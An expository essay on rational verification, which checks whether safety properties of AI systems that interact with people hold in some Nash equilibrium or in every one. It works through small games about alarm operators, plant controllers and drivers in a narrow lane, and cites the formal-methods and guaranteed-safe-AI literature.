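# Whether a safety property should hold in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium

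## Games, equilibria and the two questions a verifier can ask

Rational verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical models to check whether a system has a desired property when several decision-makers control it and each pursues its own goals rationally. Rational behaviour usually means a Nash equilibrium, a combination of plans, one for each decision-maker, in which none can do better by changing only its own plan. Many systems have several equilibria, and a property may hold in one and fail in another. A verifier, the person or program doing the checking, can therefore ask whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

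The difference matters for AI safety because AI systems work among people. A driving program shares the road with human drivers, and an alarm in a power plant helps only if the operators respond to it. Any proof that such a system is safe rests on assumptions about what those people will do. If they could settle into any of several equilibria, and nothing steers them towards a particular one, whether the system passes can depend on whether the property must hold in some equilibrium or in every one.

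### Why the people in the model have goals

Rational verification grew out of model checking, a method for proving that a program behaves as its designer intended. An engineer describes the program as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and writes the required property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic, a widely used variety, has symbols for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), so G ¬crash means that the system never enters a crash state. A run is one complete history of what the system does. A program called a model checker determines whether the property holds in every run of the model, including those no tester would think to try. If it doesn't hold, the model checker usually supplies a counterexample, which in this case is a run in which the crash occurs.

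The simplest way to model people in a system is to let them do anything, and have the model checker go through every combination of their choices. For a safety property, this amounts to assuming that the people are hostile, since the search includes the most damaging behaviour. Sometimes that assumption is right. Brice's doctoral thesis on algorithms for such problems, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (academic year 2024–2025), gives the example of a hospital elevator. Lives may depend on it, so it should reach every requested floor even while a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1.

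Brice's other example is a self-driving car with two requirements. The first is to kill nobody, inside the car or outside it, and the second is to take the passenger from one place to another in a reasonable time. If the designer insists that the first requirement hold however everyone else on the road behaves, the model includes the case in which all the drivers in the world conspire to assassinate the passenger. The best strategy against that conspiracy is to stay locked in the garage, which fails the second requirement. Brice instead models the other drivers as players with their own objectives, who act rationally in a sense the modeller has to define. Drivers who want to get home have no reason to ram a stranger, so the analysis no longer includes the conspiracy.

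Leaving goals out of a model can also hide very likely behaviour. In *Rational Verification* (2016), Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues argued that analysing everything a system could do in principle is legitimate but leaves out much of what matters. Their example is eBay, where each auction has a deadline and bidders try to wait until the last possible moment to bid, a habit known as sniping. An analyst who lists all the possible sequences of bids will find sniping among them, but will have no reason to expect it more than anything else. Sniping becomes predictable once the model includes the bidders' goal of winning cheaply.

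One could instead try to model how people actually behave, step by step. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) describes this as impractical for a human being or a complex robot, and suggests that such an agent's high-level objectives may be easier to identify. For example, it is much easier to specify that a driver wants to avoid a crash than to specify how she steers.

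A software agent has the goal somebody programmed into it, but a modeller has to guess a human operator's goal, and also guess that the operator pursues it without error. For this reason, Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) limited *Rational verification*, their survey of the field, to systems made up of software agents. They wrote that human decision-makers do not act as perfect maximisers, and that verifying systems that mix humans and software would require models from behavioural economics. At the time they knew of no work that had attempted this.

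### Strategies, profiles and equilibria

A mathematical game has players, actions available to them, and outcomes over which they have preferences. Wooldridge and colleagues let each player rank the possible runs of the system. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, give each player a numerical payoff for each run. Payoffs are more convenient here because they measure how much a player gains.

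A strategy σᵢ for player i is a rule that fixes what the player does after every possible history of play, including histories that may never arise. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) consists of one strategy for each player, and it determines a run of the system, denoted ρ(σ). The payoff of player i under σ is uᵢ(σ), and (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) is the profile in which player i switches to the strategy σ′ᵢ while the other players keep their strategies.

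A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. This does not rule out gains from joint changes, so two players can be in equilibrium even if both would be better off switching together.

A pure strategy prescribes a definite action after each history. A mixed strategy chooses the action at random, with probabilities the player sets, and uᵢ then stands for the expected payoff. An equilibrium is pure if all its strategies are pure and mixed if at least one player randomises. Wooldridge and colleagues (2016) cover only deterministic strategies and leave mixed ones for future work. This restriction can change a verifier's answer. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) proves that in some games a certain player receives a payoff of 1 in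 a mixed equilibrium but never more than 0 in a pure one. Somebody who examined only the pure equilibria would wrongly conclude that no equilibrium gives the player more than 0.

Randomness also makes it unclear what it means for a property to hold, since the same strategy profile can produce both good and bad runs. Abate and colleagues list several readings. The property may have to hold on every run, with probability one, or with some positive probability, or the verifier may ask for the probability itself. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* extends the theory to games in which chance affects what happens next. A safety claim about such a game is incomplete unless the reading is specified.

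An epsilon-equilibrium relaxes the condition by a fixed amount ε ≥ 0. The profile σ qualifies if, for every player i and every alternative σ′ᵢ,

uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) + ε.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Setting ε = 0 gives the Nash condition, and a larger ε admits more strategy profiles.

A safety check examines the AI system's strategy, so it doesn't matter whether the system could raise its own payoff by doing something else. Brice calls this player Leader. A leader-fixed equilibrium is a profile in which Leader's strategy is given and the Nash inequality holds for every other player. In other words, none of the people can gain by responding differently to the system or to each other.

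Leader-fixed equilibria can be studied as ordinary equilibria of a larger game. Brice and colleagues construct this game by building the AI system's program into the original one. Each position records both the point that play has reached and the program's internal state, so only the people still have choices to make. They prove that every equilibrium of the larger game meets the specification exactly when every rational response to the AI system does. If the designer has left parts of the program's behaviour open, an extra player called Demon makes those choices. Demon's payoff is always 0, so none of his choices is irrational, and checking all the equilibria covers every way of filling the gaps.

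### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Let M be a system together with the preferences of its players, NE(M) the set of its Nash equilibria, and φ a temporal-logic property. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Wooldridge and colleagues pose these problems:

- E-Nash, the existential check: is there a profile σ in NE(M) such that ρ(σ) ⊨ φ?
- A-Nash, the universal check: does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ for all profiles σ in NE(M)?
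- Non-emptiness: is NE(M) ≠ ∅, in other words, does the game have any equilibrium at all?

They read E-Nash informally as the question whether φ could come true as the result of rational choices, and they introduce A-Nash as its obvious counterpart. Either question can be answered by negating the answer to the other for "not φ". The property φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium violates it, so a program that searches for an equilibrium satisfying "not φ" also settles the universal check. (With mixed strategies, the whole requirement must be negated, so "φ holds with probability one" becomes "φ holds with probability less than one".) Non-emptiness is the existential check for a property that is true of every run. It is worth naming separately because some games have no equilibrium, and the universal check then succeeds trivially. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*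 (2025) gives a one-player example, in which the player always gains by waiting one more round but not by waiting for ever.

The 2016 paper includes an example where the two checks give different results. Two computers share files. At each step, each computer tries either to upload or to download, and a download succeeds only if the other computer is uploading at that moment. Each computer's goal is to download successfully infinitely often. If both always try to download, neither succeeds, but this is still an equilibrium because no change of strategy helps a computer whose partner never uploads. In another equilibrium, the computers cooperate and both reach their goals. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and in each one either both computers reach their goals or neither does. The property "both computers keep downloading successfully" therefore passes the existential check but fails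 the universal check.

The term "rational verification" can refer to either check, so a statement that a system has passed it means little unless the reader knows whether the property was checked in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Wooldridge and colleagues use the term for both. Brice defines it as checking whether all leader-fixed equilibria give Leader a payoff above some threshold, and he notes that other authors use the same term for checking whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Engineers who construct a strategy for the AI system, instead of checking an existing one, face the same choice between cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis.

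### Where people enter a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious use of such proofs in AI safety. It argues that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, as society already expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. Each guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, but cautions that world models of this quality remain challenging to construct.

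The definitions above fit this scheme with little adjustment. The people are part of the world model, the property φ is the specification, and the AI system is Leader. The scheme does not specify how the people in the model should behave. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will often have to include people, and doubt that anyone can produce a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every combination of those behaviours.

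The result then depends on which behaviours the set includes. A set that is too broad brings back the problem of the car in the garage. One that is too narrow may leave out something people will do, and what they do can depend on the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a test in which an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in. If human drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them, the test result may no longer apply. A list of behaviours drawn up before the vehicles arrived could become outdated in the same way. With leader-fixed equilibria, at least, the set of rational responses changes when the AI system's strategy does.

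Dalrymple and colleagues originally proposed requiring safety under every combination of behaviours. Once we replace the set of behaviours with a set of equilibria, the verifier must choose whether to require safety in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Each question has its own literature and algorithms in game theory.

### The alarm game

A small game with invented payoffs can show the difference between the verifier's two questions. An AI controller monitors a plant and raises an alarm whenever its sensors indicate a fault. Two human operators, Ana and Ben, hear the alarm in different rooms. Each can check the equipment by hand or trust the controller to deal with the fault. The operators catch the fault only if both of them check. If both check, each gets a payoff of 4. An operator who trusts the controller gets 3, whatever the other does, and an operator who checks alone gets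 0.

| | Ben checks | Ben trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ana trusts** | Ana 3, Ben 0 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

The controller's strategy is fixed to sound the alarm at every fault, so the equilibria between Ana and Ben are leader-fixed equilibria and the controller needs no payoff. The specification is G(fault → F caught), which means that whenever a fault occurs, the operators eventually catch it.

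Let q be the probability that Ben checks. If Ana checks, her expected payoff is 4 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 4q. If she trusts the machine, she gets 3 for certain. Checking is therefore better for her when q is above 3/4, worse when q is below 3/4, and equally good when q is exactly 3/4. The same is true for Ben, with q replaced by the probability that Ana checks.

If Ana is certain to check, Ben gets 4 by checking and 3 by trusting, so he checks too. Ana then has no reason to change, so both checking is an equilibrium. If Ana is certain to trust the machine, Ben gets 0 by checking and 3 by trusting, so he trusts it too. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. If Ana randomises, both actions must give her the same expected payoff, which requires q = 3/4. Ben is then randomising too, so for the same reason Ana must check with probability 3/4. These are the game's only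 three equilibria.

In the mixed equilibrium, the operators catch the fault with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56 percent. With probability 6/16 exactly one of them checks and the fault is missed, and with probability 1/16 neither checks. Each operator's expected payoff is 3, the same as if both had trusted the machine.

The answer to the existential question is yes, because the operators catch every fault in the equilibrium where both check. The universal question is whether they catch every fault in all three equilibria, and the answer is no because they catch none when both trust the machine. The answer is still no if the specification only requires the probability of catching a fault to be at least one half. The mixed equilibrium meets that requirement with a probability of 9/16, but the probability is zero when both operators trust the machine, which fails any threshold above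 zero.

The same numbers illustrate epsilon-equilibrium. If each operator checks 99 times in 100, neither is playing a best response, because each would gain 0.0096 by always checking. The profile is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, and the operators catch about 98 percent of faults. If Ana checks and Ben trusts the machine, Ana would gain 3 by trusting it too, and Ben would gain 1 by checking too. That profile is an epsilon-equilibrium only if ε is at least 3.

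The system would also fail if the verifier let the operators do anything, since only one of the four combinations in the table catches the fault. Giving Ana and Ben goals rules out two of the three bad combinations, because those in which only one of them checks are not pure equilibria. The third, in which neither checks, is still an equilibrium, and two sensible people could choose it given these payoffs. Both would get more by checking together, but an operator who trusts the machine gets 3 whatever the other does.

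## What each answer proves about safety

In the alarm game, the operators catch every fault in one equilibrium and none in another. Showing that a safety property holds in some equilibrium of such a system, or in every equilibrium, proves different things depending on what the engineer knows about how the operators will play.

### If people play some equilibrium

Let σ₀ be the AI system's strategy and NE(σ₀) the set of leader-fixed equilibria, in which the people respond to σ₀ and to each other. Let Safe(φ) be the set of profiles whose run satisfies the safety property φ. Suppose the model gives the people's options and payoffs correctly, the AI system follows σ₀, and the people end up in some equilibrium. Then the profile they actually play, τ, belongs to NE(σ₀), and the engineer knows nothing else about it.

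If the universal check succeeds, every member of NE(σ₀) is in Safe(φ). Since τ is in NE(σ₀), it is also in Safe(φ), so the actual run satisfies the property. The engineer does not need to know which equilibrium τ is.

If only the existential check succeeds, some profile σ belongs to both NE(σ₀) and Safe(φ), but the assumptions don't connect σ with τ. In the alarm game, σ could be the profile in which both operators check, while τ is the one in which both trust the machine. The engineer has proved that safe play is possible, but not that it will happen.

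Provided that the game has at least one equilibrium, the possible answers establish the following:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| **Does φ hold in some equilibrium?** | Safe play is possible | Play will violate φ |
| **Does φ hold in every equilibrium?** | Play will satisfy φ | Unsafe play is possible |

A criterion for approving systems is sound if it never approves one whose actual play, under the stated assumptions about people, can violate the property φ. The universal check is sound by the argument above. It is also no stricter than necessary, because if even one equilibrium violates φ, people might be playing that one, so any sound criterion has to reject the system.

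The only way to approve more systems without giving up soundness is to learn more about which equilibria people will play. If an engineer has good evidence that people will play an equilibrium in a smaller set K, only the equilibria in K have to be safe. If K contains a single equilibrium, being safe in some member of K is the same as being safe in every member. The argument against the existential check therefore applies only when nobody knows which equilibrium people will reach.

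Ordinary model checking has the same asymmetry. No engineer would certify a program because one of its runs avoids a crash. When a game has several equilibria, the theory predicts only that people will play one of them. But each equilibrium on its own looks like a prediction of what sensible people will do, so it is easier to make the mistake of certifying a system because one equilibrium is safe.

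### Searching for the bad equilibrium

The existential check is still the right tool for finding unsafe equilibria, because a search for an equilibrium that violates φ also settles the universal check. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm for this search. When the algorithm finds a violating equilibrium, it constructs the players' strategies, which give the engineer a counterexample.

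One of their test cases is a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server is either serving clients or gossiping, which means exchanging updates with the other servers. Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often. The danger is that the servers do nothing else and the clients wait for ever. An existential query returned no equilibrium in which all the servers gossip for ever. A universal query confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server returns to its clients infinitely often.

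An engineer learns more from a counterexample of this kind than from an ordinary crash trace, in which somebody may have done something that no sensible person would do. The engineer can't dismiss a bad equilibrium as a slip, because nobody in it can gain by acting differently alone. For the alarm game, the search would return the profile in which both operators hear the alarm and trust the machine. A louder siren would not help, since both operators already hear the alarm.

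A "no" to the existential question about φ itself is also useful. It means that no equilibrium is safe, so the designer has to change the system or the incentives, because training, signs or advice alone can't bring people to a safe equilibrium. A "yes" certifies safety only if there is a reason to expect the safe equilibrium in particular.

### When one safe equilibrium is enough

One such reason is that the designer can tell everyone what to do. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) builds on this idea. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from its specification, and traditionally the program has to meet the specification against a hostile environment. *Rational Synthesis* instead gives each agent in the environment its own goal. Its method produces a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every other agent. If everybody follows the suggestions,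 the run must satisfy the specification. The suggested strategies must also form an equilibrium among the agents once the system's strategy is fixed.

They defend the approach with the example of a technical standard published by a recognised authority such as the IEEE, an engineering association. A programmer who implements the standard tends to assume that her program will meet other programs that implement it too. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium, she has no incentive to depart from it. A designer who can publish such a standard therefore needs only one good equilibrium to exist.

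The example depends on several conditions, including how confident Ana is that Ben will check. Suppose the plant manager tells Ana and Ben to check at every alarm. Ana gains by obeying only if she thinks the probability that Ben will check is above 3/4. If she is 70 percent sure that Ben received the message, and expects him to trust the machine otherwise, her expected payoff from checking is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Trusting the machine gives her 3, so she ignores the instruction.

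Now suppose both operators have the message and Ana is certain Ben has it, but she knows he is only 70 percent sure that she has it. By the same calculation, Ben will trust the machine. Ana can work this out, so she trusts the machine too, and nobody catches the fault. To rule out such chains of doubt, the recommendation must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

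Even common knowledge of the manager's advice doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Ana and Ben may both know what the manager advised but expect each other to ignore it, which makes ignoring it the best response for each. For the advice to work, each must also expect the other to follow it.

Players in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by leaving it together, so a further condition concerns groups. Suppose we change the alarm game so that each operator gets 5 when both trust the machine, perhaps because they can go home early. Both checking is still an equilibrium, since an operator who stops checking alone drops from 4 to 3. But if Ana and Ben can talk, they can agree to stop checking and gain 1 each.

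*Synthesis with rational environments* (Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi, 2016) defines two properties of a strategy profile. A profile is h-resilient if no group of up to h players can benefit any of its members by changing strategy together. Nash equilibrium is the case h = 1. A profile is t-immune if none of the other players ends up worse off when up to t players depart from it for any reason.

With the original payoffs, the safe equilibrium of the alarm game is 2-resilient, because 4 is the most anyone can get. But it is not even 1-immune, because Ana's payoff falls from 4 to 0 if Ben stops checking. The unsafe equilibrium is 1-immune but not 2-resilient. Each operator who follows a recommendation to check therefore takes a risk that they could avoid by doing nothing.

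Ties cause a different problem. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching strategies alone, but a player may be able to switch without losing anything. Kupferman and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of which has two ways to reach its goal. Both ways are dominant strategies, meaning that they are best whatever anyone else does, but the system's specification holds only if each agent chooses one particular way. A designer can recommend the right choices, but the agents do equally well if they ignore the recommendation. The problem is worse for an agent whose goal fails in the recommended profile and who can't achieve it by switching alone. That agent gets a payoff of 0 whatever it does, so it has no incentive to follow any strategy at all.

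Finally, an equilibrium may depend on threats that nobody would carry out. The algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues constructs strategies in which the players follow a planned run and punish any player who departs from it. The Nash condition doesn't require the punishment to be worthwhile for those who impose it. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. It is a Nash equilibrium for the proposer to demand everything and for the other player to reject every offer, because no different demand would help the proposer. Yet if the proposer did offer a share, the other player would lose by rejecting it.

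An equilibrium can depend on threats of punishment that people might not carry out. A program carries out whatever punishments are written into it, but an operator may not sabotage her own shift to punish a colleague. The usual remedy is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium after every possible history, including those the plan never reaches. A designer who wants people to follow a recommendation would do better to choose an equilibrium of this kind.

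All these conditions can hold for a small crew that trains together, or for programs written to a common standard. They are much harder to defend for strangers who meet an autonomous vehicle at a junction.

### Safety without a recommendation

Kupferman and colleagues consider the cooperative setting "too optimistic" for many uses. Rational agents may choose a different strategy that is just as good for them, and sometimes the designer cannot send them a suggestion. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, Koide, Takata and Seki (2024) add that real systems may rarely have an opportunity to make suggestions to their environment.

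The non-cooperative version that Kupferman and colleagues propose produces a strategy for the system and nothing else. The specification must hold in every equilibrium that the other agents could form around that strategy. Write Eq(σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) for the condition that none of the players 1 to n gains by changing strategy alone while σ₀ stays as it is, and φ for the statement that the resulting run meets the specification. The two problems are then:

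- Cooperative: ∃σ₀ ∃σ₁ … ∃σₙ [Eq(σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) ∧ φ]
- Non-cooperative: ∃σ₀ ∀σ₁ … ∀σₙ [Eq(σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) → φ]

*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) sets out both problems in this form. The two formulas differ in their connective as well as their quantifiers. In the cooperative problem, the designer chooses everyone's strategy, so the formula uses "and" to require that those strategies be both an equilibrium and safe. In the non-cooperative problem, people choose their own strategies, so the formula uses "implies" to require safety only if their choices are an equilibrium. Choices that are not an equilibrium make the implication true automatically and don't count against the system. Deleting Eq from the non-cooperative formula gives the traditional problem, in which φ must hold whatever anyone does.

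An engineer verifying an existing system already has σ₀, so the first quantifier disappears from both formulas, leaving the existential check and the universal check on leader-fixed equilibria. In *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*, Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024) call the universal check "rational verification", as Brice does.

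Kupferman and colleagues use a variant of the file-sharing game to show that the versions differ. In this variant, a server may let an agent download only if the other agent uploaded in the previous step. The server's specification is that both agents upload infinitely often, but each agent cares only about downloading. The server can't succeed against hostile agents, because nothing forces them to upload. The cooperative problem has a solution, in which the server allows every download the rules permit and suggests that each agent play tit for tat, uploading first and then copying what the other agent did.

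The non-cooperative problem has no solution because, as in the original game, the agents are also in equilibrium if neither ever uploads, and the specification then fails.

Rational agents may not play tit for tat even if the server suggests it. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017) point out in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* that the cooperative guarantee lasts only as long as the agents agree to follow the chosen equilibrium. If they don't, they may play another equilibrium that violates the specification. The Nash condition doesn't rule this out, because it compares the suggested profile only with profiles in which one player has changed strategy. It doesn't cover agents who never adopted the suggested profile because they expected from the start that nobody would upload.

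The non-cooperative requirement is demanding but weaker than safety against hostile behaviour. Condurache and colleagues describe a small game between a controller and two agents. Under the strategy they propose, the controller can miss its goal only if one of the agents chooses action b, but that agent would reach its own goal by choosing a. No equilibrium therefore includes b, and the controller meets the requirement even though a malicious agent could defeat it.

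Kupferman and colleagues also describe a cash machine whose specification holds in every equilibrium between its two customers. One program pays out money, and another signals a failure if one customer's request interferes with the other's withdrawal. The specification lets the machine either serve every request or signal a failure and pay nothing from then on. It holds in every equilibrium partly because it allows a shutdown, so the customers don't have to coordinate well for the machine to satisfy it.

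### Whether the AI system is itself a player

Some definitions count the AI system among the players whose strategies must be in equilibrium, and others take its strategy as given. This choice can reverse the result of a safety check. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez and colleagues require that no agent in the whole system can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fisman and colleagues apply this requirement only to the agents around the system. Koide and colleagues do both, using an ordinary Nash equilibrium for the cooperative problem and a leader-fixed one for the non-cooperative problem.

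In one example, a plant has a single operator, Carla. When a fault occurs, the controller can shut the plant down or wait for Carla to deal with it. She can check the equipment or trust the controller. If the controller waits and Carla trusts it, nobody handles the fault. The modeller gives the controller a payoff of 1 when the fault is handled and 0 otherwise. Carla finds checking tedious, so she gets 1 for trusting the controller and 0 for checking.

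| | Carla checks | Carla trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller shuts down** | Controller 1, Carla 0 | Controller 1, Carla 1 |
| **Controller waits** | Controller 1, Carla 0 | Controller 0, Carla 1 |

Carla always does better by trusting the controller. If the controller is a player, its best response is to shut the plant down, and these choices form the game's only equilibrium. The controller handles every fault in that equilibrium, so the system passes both the existential and the universal check.

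But suppose the program installed in the plant waits. With that strategy fixed, Carla's only best response is still to trust the controller, and every fault goes unhandled. The system fails both checks. By treating the controller as a player, the modeller replaced the installed program with one that pursues safety perfectly, and so assumed away the defect the analysis was supposed to find.

This holds beyond the example. A profile containing σ₀ is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if it is a leader-fixed equilibrium and the AI system can't gain by switching. Suppose the system's payoff is 1 when φ holds and 0 when it doesn't. Wherever φ holds, the system already has the highest possible payoff and can't gain, so the added condition never removes a safe equilibrium. It can remove only equilibria in which φ fails and the system could have prevented the failure by acting differently. Those are exactly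 the equilibria a verifier needs to see when looking for faults in the program.

The existential question is less sensitive to the definition of equilibrium. With the same payoffs of 0 and 1 and no randomness, a safe leader-fixed equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium. Condurache and colleagues can therefore use leader-fixed equilibria for the cooperative problem, where others use ordinary ones, and get the same answers in such games. When payoffs are probabilities of success, the answers can differ, because a system that succeeds often enough to meet its target may still be able to raise its probability of success.

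Counting the AI system as a player can also make a good system fail the universal check. In Fisman and colleagues' version of the file-sharing game, the system being designed controls one of the two computers. If that computer follows tit for tat, the other can keep downloading only by continuing to upload, so every best response to the system also achieves the system's goal, and the check succeeds. If the system's strategy can vary too, the check must also cover the equilibrium in which neither computer ever uploads. It then fails because of behaviour that the deployed program would never show.

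The leader-fixed version is therefore appropriate for a program whose behaviour the engineer can describe. It assumes that people respond to the strategy the machine really follows. This assumption is unproblematic in the theory, because the system announces its strategy before anyone else moves. In practice, an operator who has misunderstood a new controller may respond in a way that suits the machine she imagines but not the real one, and her behaviour need not be part of any equilibrium.

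Limited information about the state of the plant is less of an obstacle. Berthon and colleagues prove that when everyone else's strategy is fixed and deterministic, a player who sees only part of what happens can achieve any goal that a fully informed player could. The player's moves then determine a single run, so the player can plan them in advance. So every equilibrium among partly informed people is also an equilibrium among fully informed people. A universal check that assumes full information therefore covers partly informed people too, as long as nobody randomises and they predict each other's strategies correctly.

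Modelling an AI system as a player assumes that it competently pursues the payoff the modeller gave it, which is often what a safety case has to establish. Modelling it this way may still seem the only practical option, because modern AI systems often learn or plan in ways that no engineer can write down as an explicit strategy. The Demon construction of Brice and colleagues avoids the assumption by letting the unknown parts of the program do anything and requiring safety in every case. The verifier can still treat another company's AI system on the same road like a human driver, as a player with goals of its own, because the verifier isn't certifying that system.

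## When players follow different equilibria

The universal check is sound only if the people in the model end up in some equilibrium. This assumes less coordination than the existential check does, because any equilibrium will do, but everyone must still reach the same one. If people follow strategies from different equilibria, which is called miscoordination, the combined profile may not be an equilibrium, and then the verifier has not checked it.

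### The passing game

A navigation system sends two drivers, Dora and Emil, into a narrow lane from opposite ends. Each can keep to their own left, keep to their own right, or stop. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass at full speed and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash and each gets 0. If at least one stops, they edge past each other slowly and each gets 0.6.

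| | Emil keeps left | Emil keeps right | Emil stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 (crash) | 0.6, 0.6 |
| **Dora keeps right** | 0, 0 (crash) | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| **Dora stops** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The navigation system has a fixed strategy, so the equilibria between the drivers are leader-fixed equilibria. The specification is G ¬crash.

Suppose Emil keeps left with probability ℓ, keeps right with probability r and stops with probability s. Dora's expected payoff is ℓ + 0.6s if she keeps left, r + 0.6s if she keeps right and 0.6 if she stops. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 0.6 equals 0.6ℓ + 0.6r + 0.6s. Keeping left is therefore at least as good for her as stopping exactly when 0.4ℓ ≥ 0.6r, or ℓ ≥ 1.5r. Similarly, keeping right is at least as good as stopping exactly when r ≥ 1.5ℓ. The same conditions hold for Emil, with Dora's probabilities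 in place of his.

No equilibrium of this game, pure or mixed, has any chance of a crash. Suppose one did. Then one driver, say Dora, keeps left with positive probability while the other, Emil, keeps right with positive probability. Dora keeps left only if Emil is at least 1.5 times as likely to keep left as right, so Emil must sometimes keep left too. Since he uses both sides, both must be best responses for him, which requires Dora to be at least 1.5 times as likely to keep left as right and at least 1.5 times as likely to keep right as left. Both conditions can hold only if she never keeps left or right, which contradicts the assumption that she sometimes keeps left.

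The same inequalities give the complete list of equilibria. Both drivers may keep left, or both may keep right. In every other equilibrium, one driver stops for certain. The other either stops too or drives on with some probability, as long as neither left nor right is more than 1.5 times as likely as the other. The system passes the universal check.

Suppose Dora learned to drive where everybody keeps left, and Emil where everybody keeps right. Each assumes the other has the same habits. Dora keeps left, which is her part of one safe equilibrium, and Emil keeps right, which is his part of another, so they are certain to crash. Either driver would gain 1 by switching sides alone, so this profile is not even close to an equilibrium, and the universal check does not cover it.

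The problem arises only when at least two people have to predict each other. If Dora's car drove itself and always kept left, and Emil knew this, his only best response would be to keep left too. If he didn't know which side it kept to, he would have to guess, as he does with a stranger.

### Without the option to stop

Suppose the lane has no room to stop, so each driver can only keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are still equilibria, and they are the only pure ones. There is now also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver keeps left with probability one half, so they crash half the time. Neither driver can gain by changing, because each side gives an expected payoff of 0.5 when the other driver is equally likely to keep left or right.

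A verifier will therefore approve the lane if they admit only pure strategies, but reject it if they also admit mixed ones. Researchers face this choice in practice. Condurache and colleagues, for example, define a strategy as a rule that assigns a single action to each history, so their non-cooperative problem covers only pure equilibria. In the original passing game, the option to stop removes the mixed equilibrium, because a driver facing even odds would rather stop for 0.6 than choose a side for an expected 0.5. The universal check then succeeds, but the option does not help Dora and Emil if each is confident about the wrong side.

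*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes almost the same game as an example, with a payoff of 1 for matching and −10 for a mismatch. It has the same three equilibria. In the mixed one, each player still chooses at even odds, so the players mismatch half the time however large the penalty is.

Mixed equilibria matter here even though drivers don't toss coins to decide which side to take. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as what the other players believe about that player's choice. Dora may be quite sure that she will keep left, while Emil, who has no idea which side she will take, gives each an even chance. If half the drivers in a region habitually keep left and half keep right, and everyone knows those figures, then half of all meetings end in a crash even though nobody has randomised.

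A game can also have no equilibria if mixed strategies are left out. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always gain by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. A check that a safety property holds in every pure equilibrium then passes trivially, because there are none to check. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

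### When combining equilibria does no harm

Nash also identified the condition that the passing game lacks. He calls a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium always produces an equilibrium. By making such replacements one player at a time, he shows that every combination of equilibrium strategies in a solvable game is an equilibrium. The universal check therefore covers miscoordination in these games, provided that each player follows a strategy from some equilibrium.

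Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are solvable. Let u(x, y) be the amount that player 2 pays player 1 when they use strategies x and y, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be equilibria. Player 1 wants u to be high and player 2 wants it to be low, so neither can gain by switching only if

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal. Against y′, player 1 can't get more than u(x′, y′), and x gives that amount. Against x, player 2 can't reduce player 1's payoff below u(x, y), and y′ reduces it to that amount. So (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, and a player's equilibrium strategy gives the same payoff whichever equilibrium the opponent follows.

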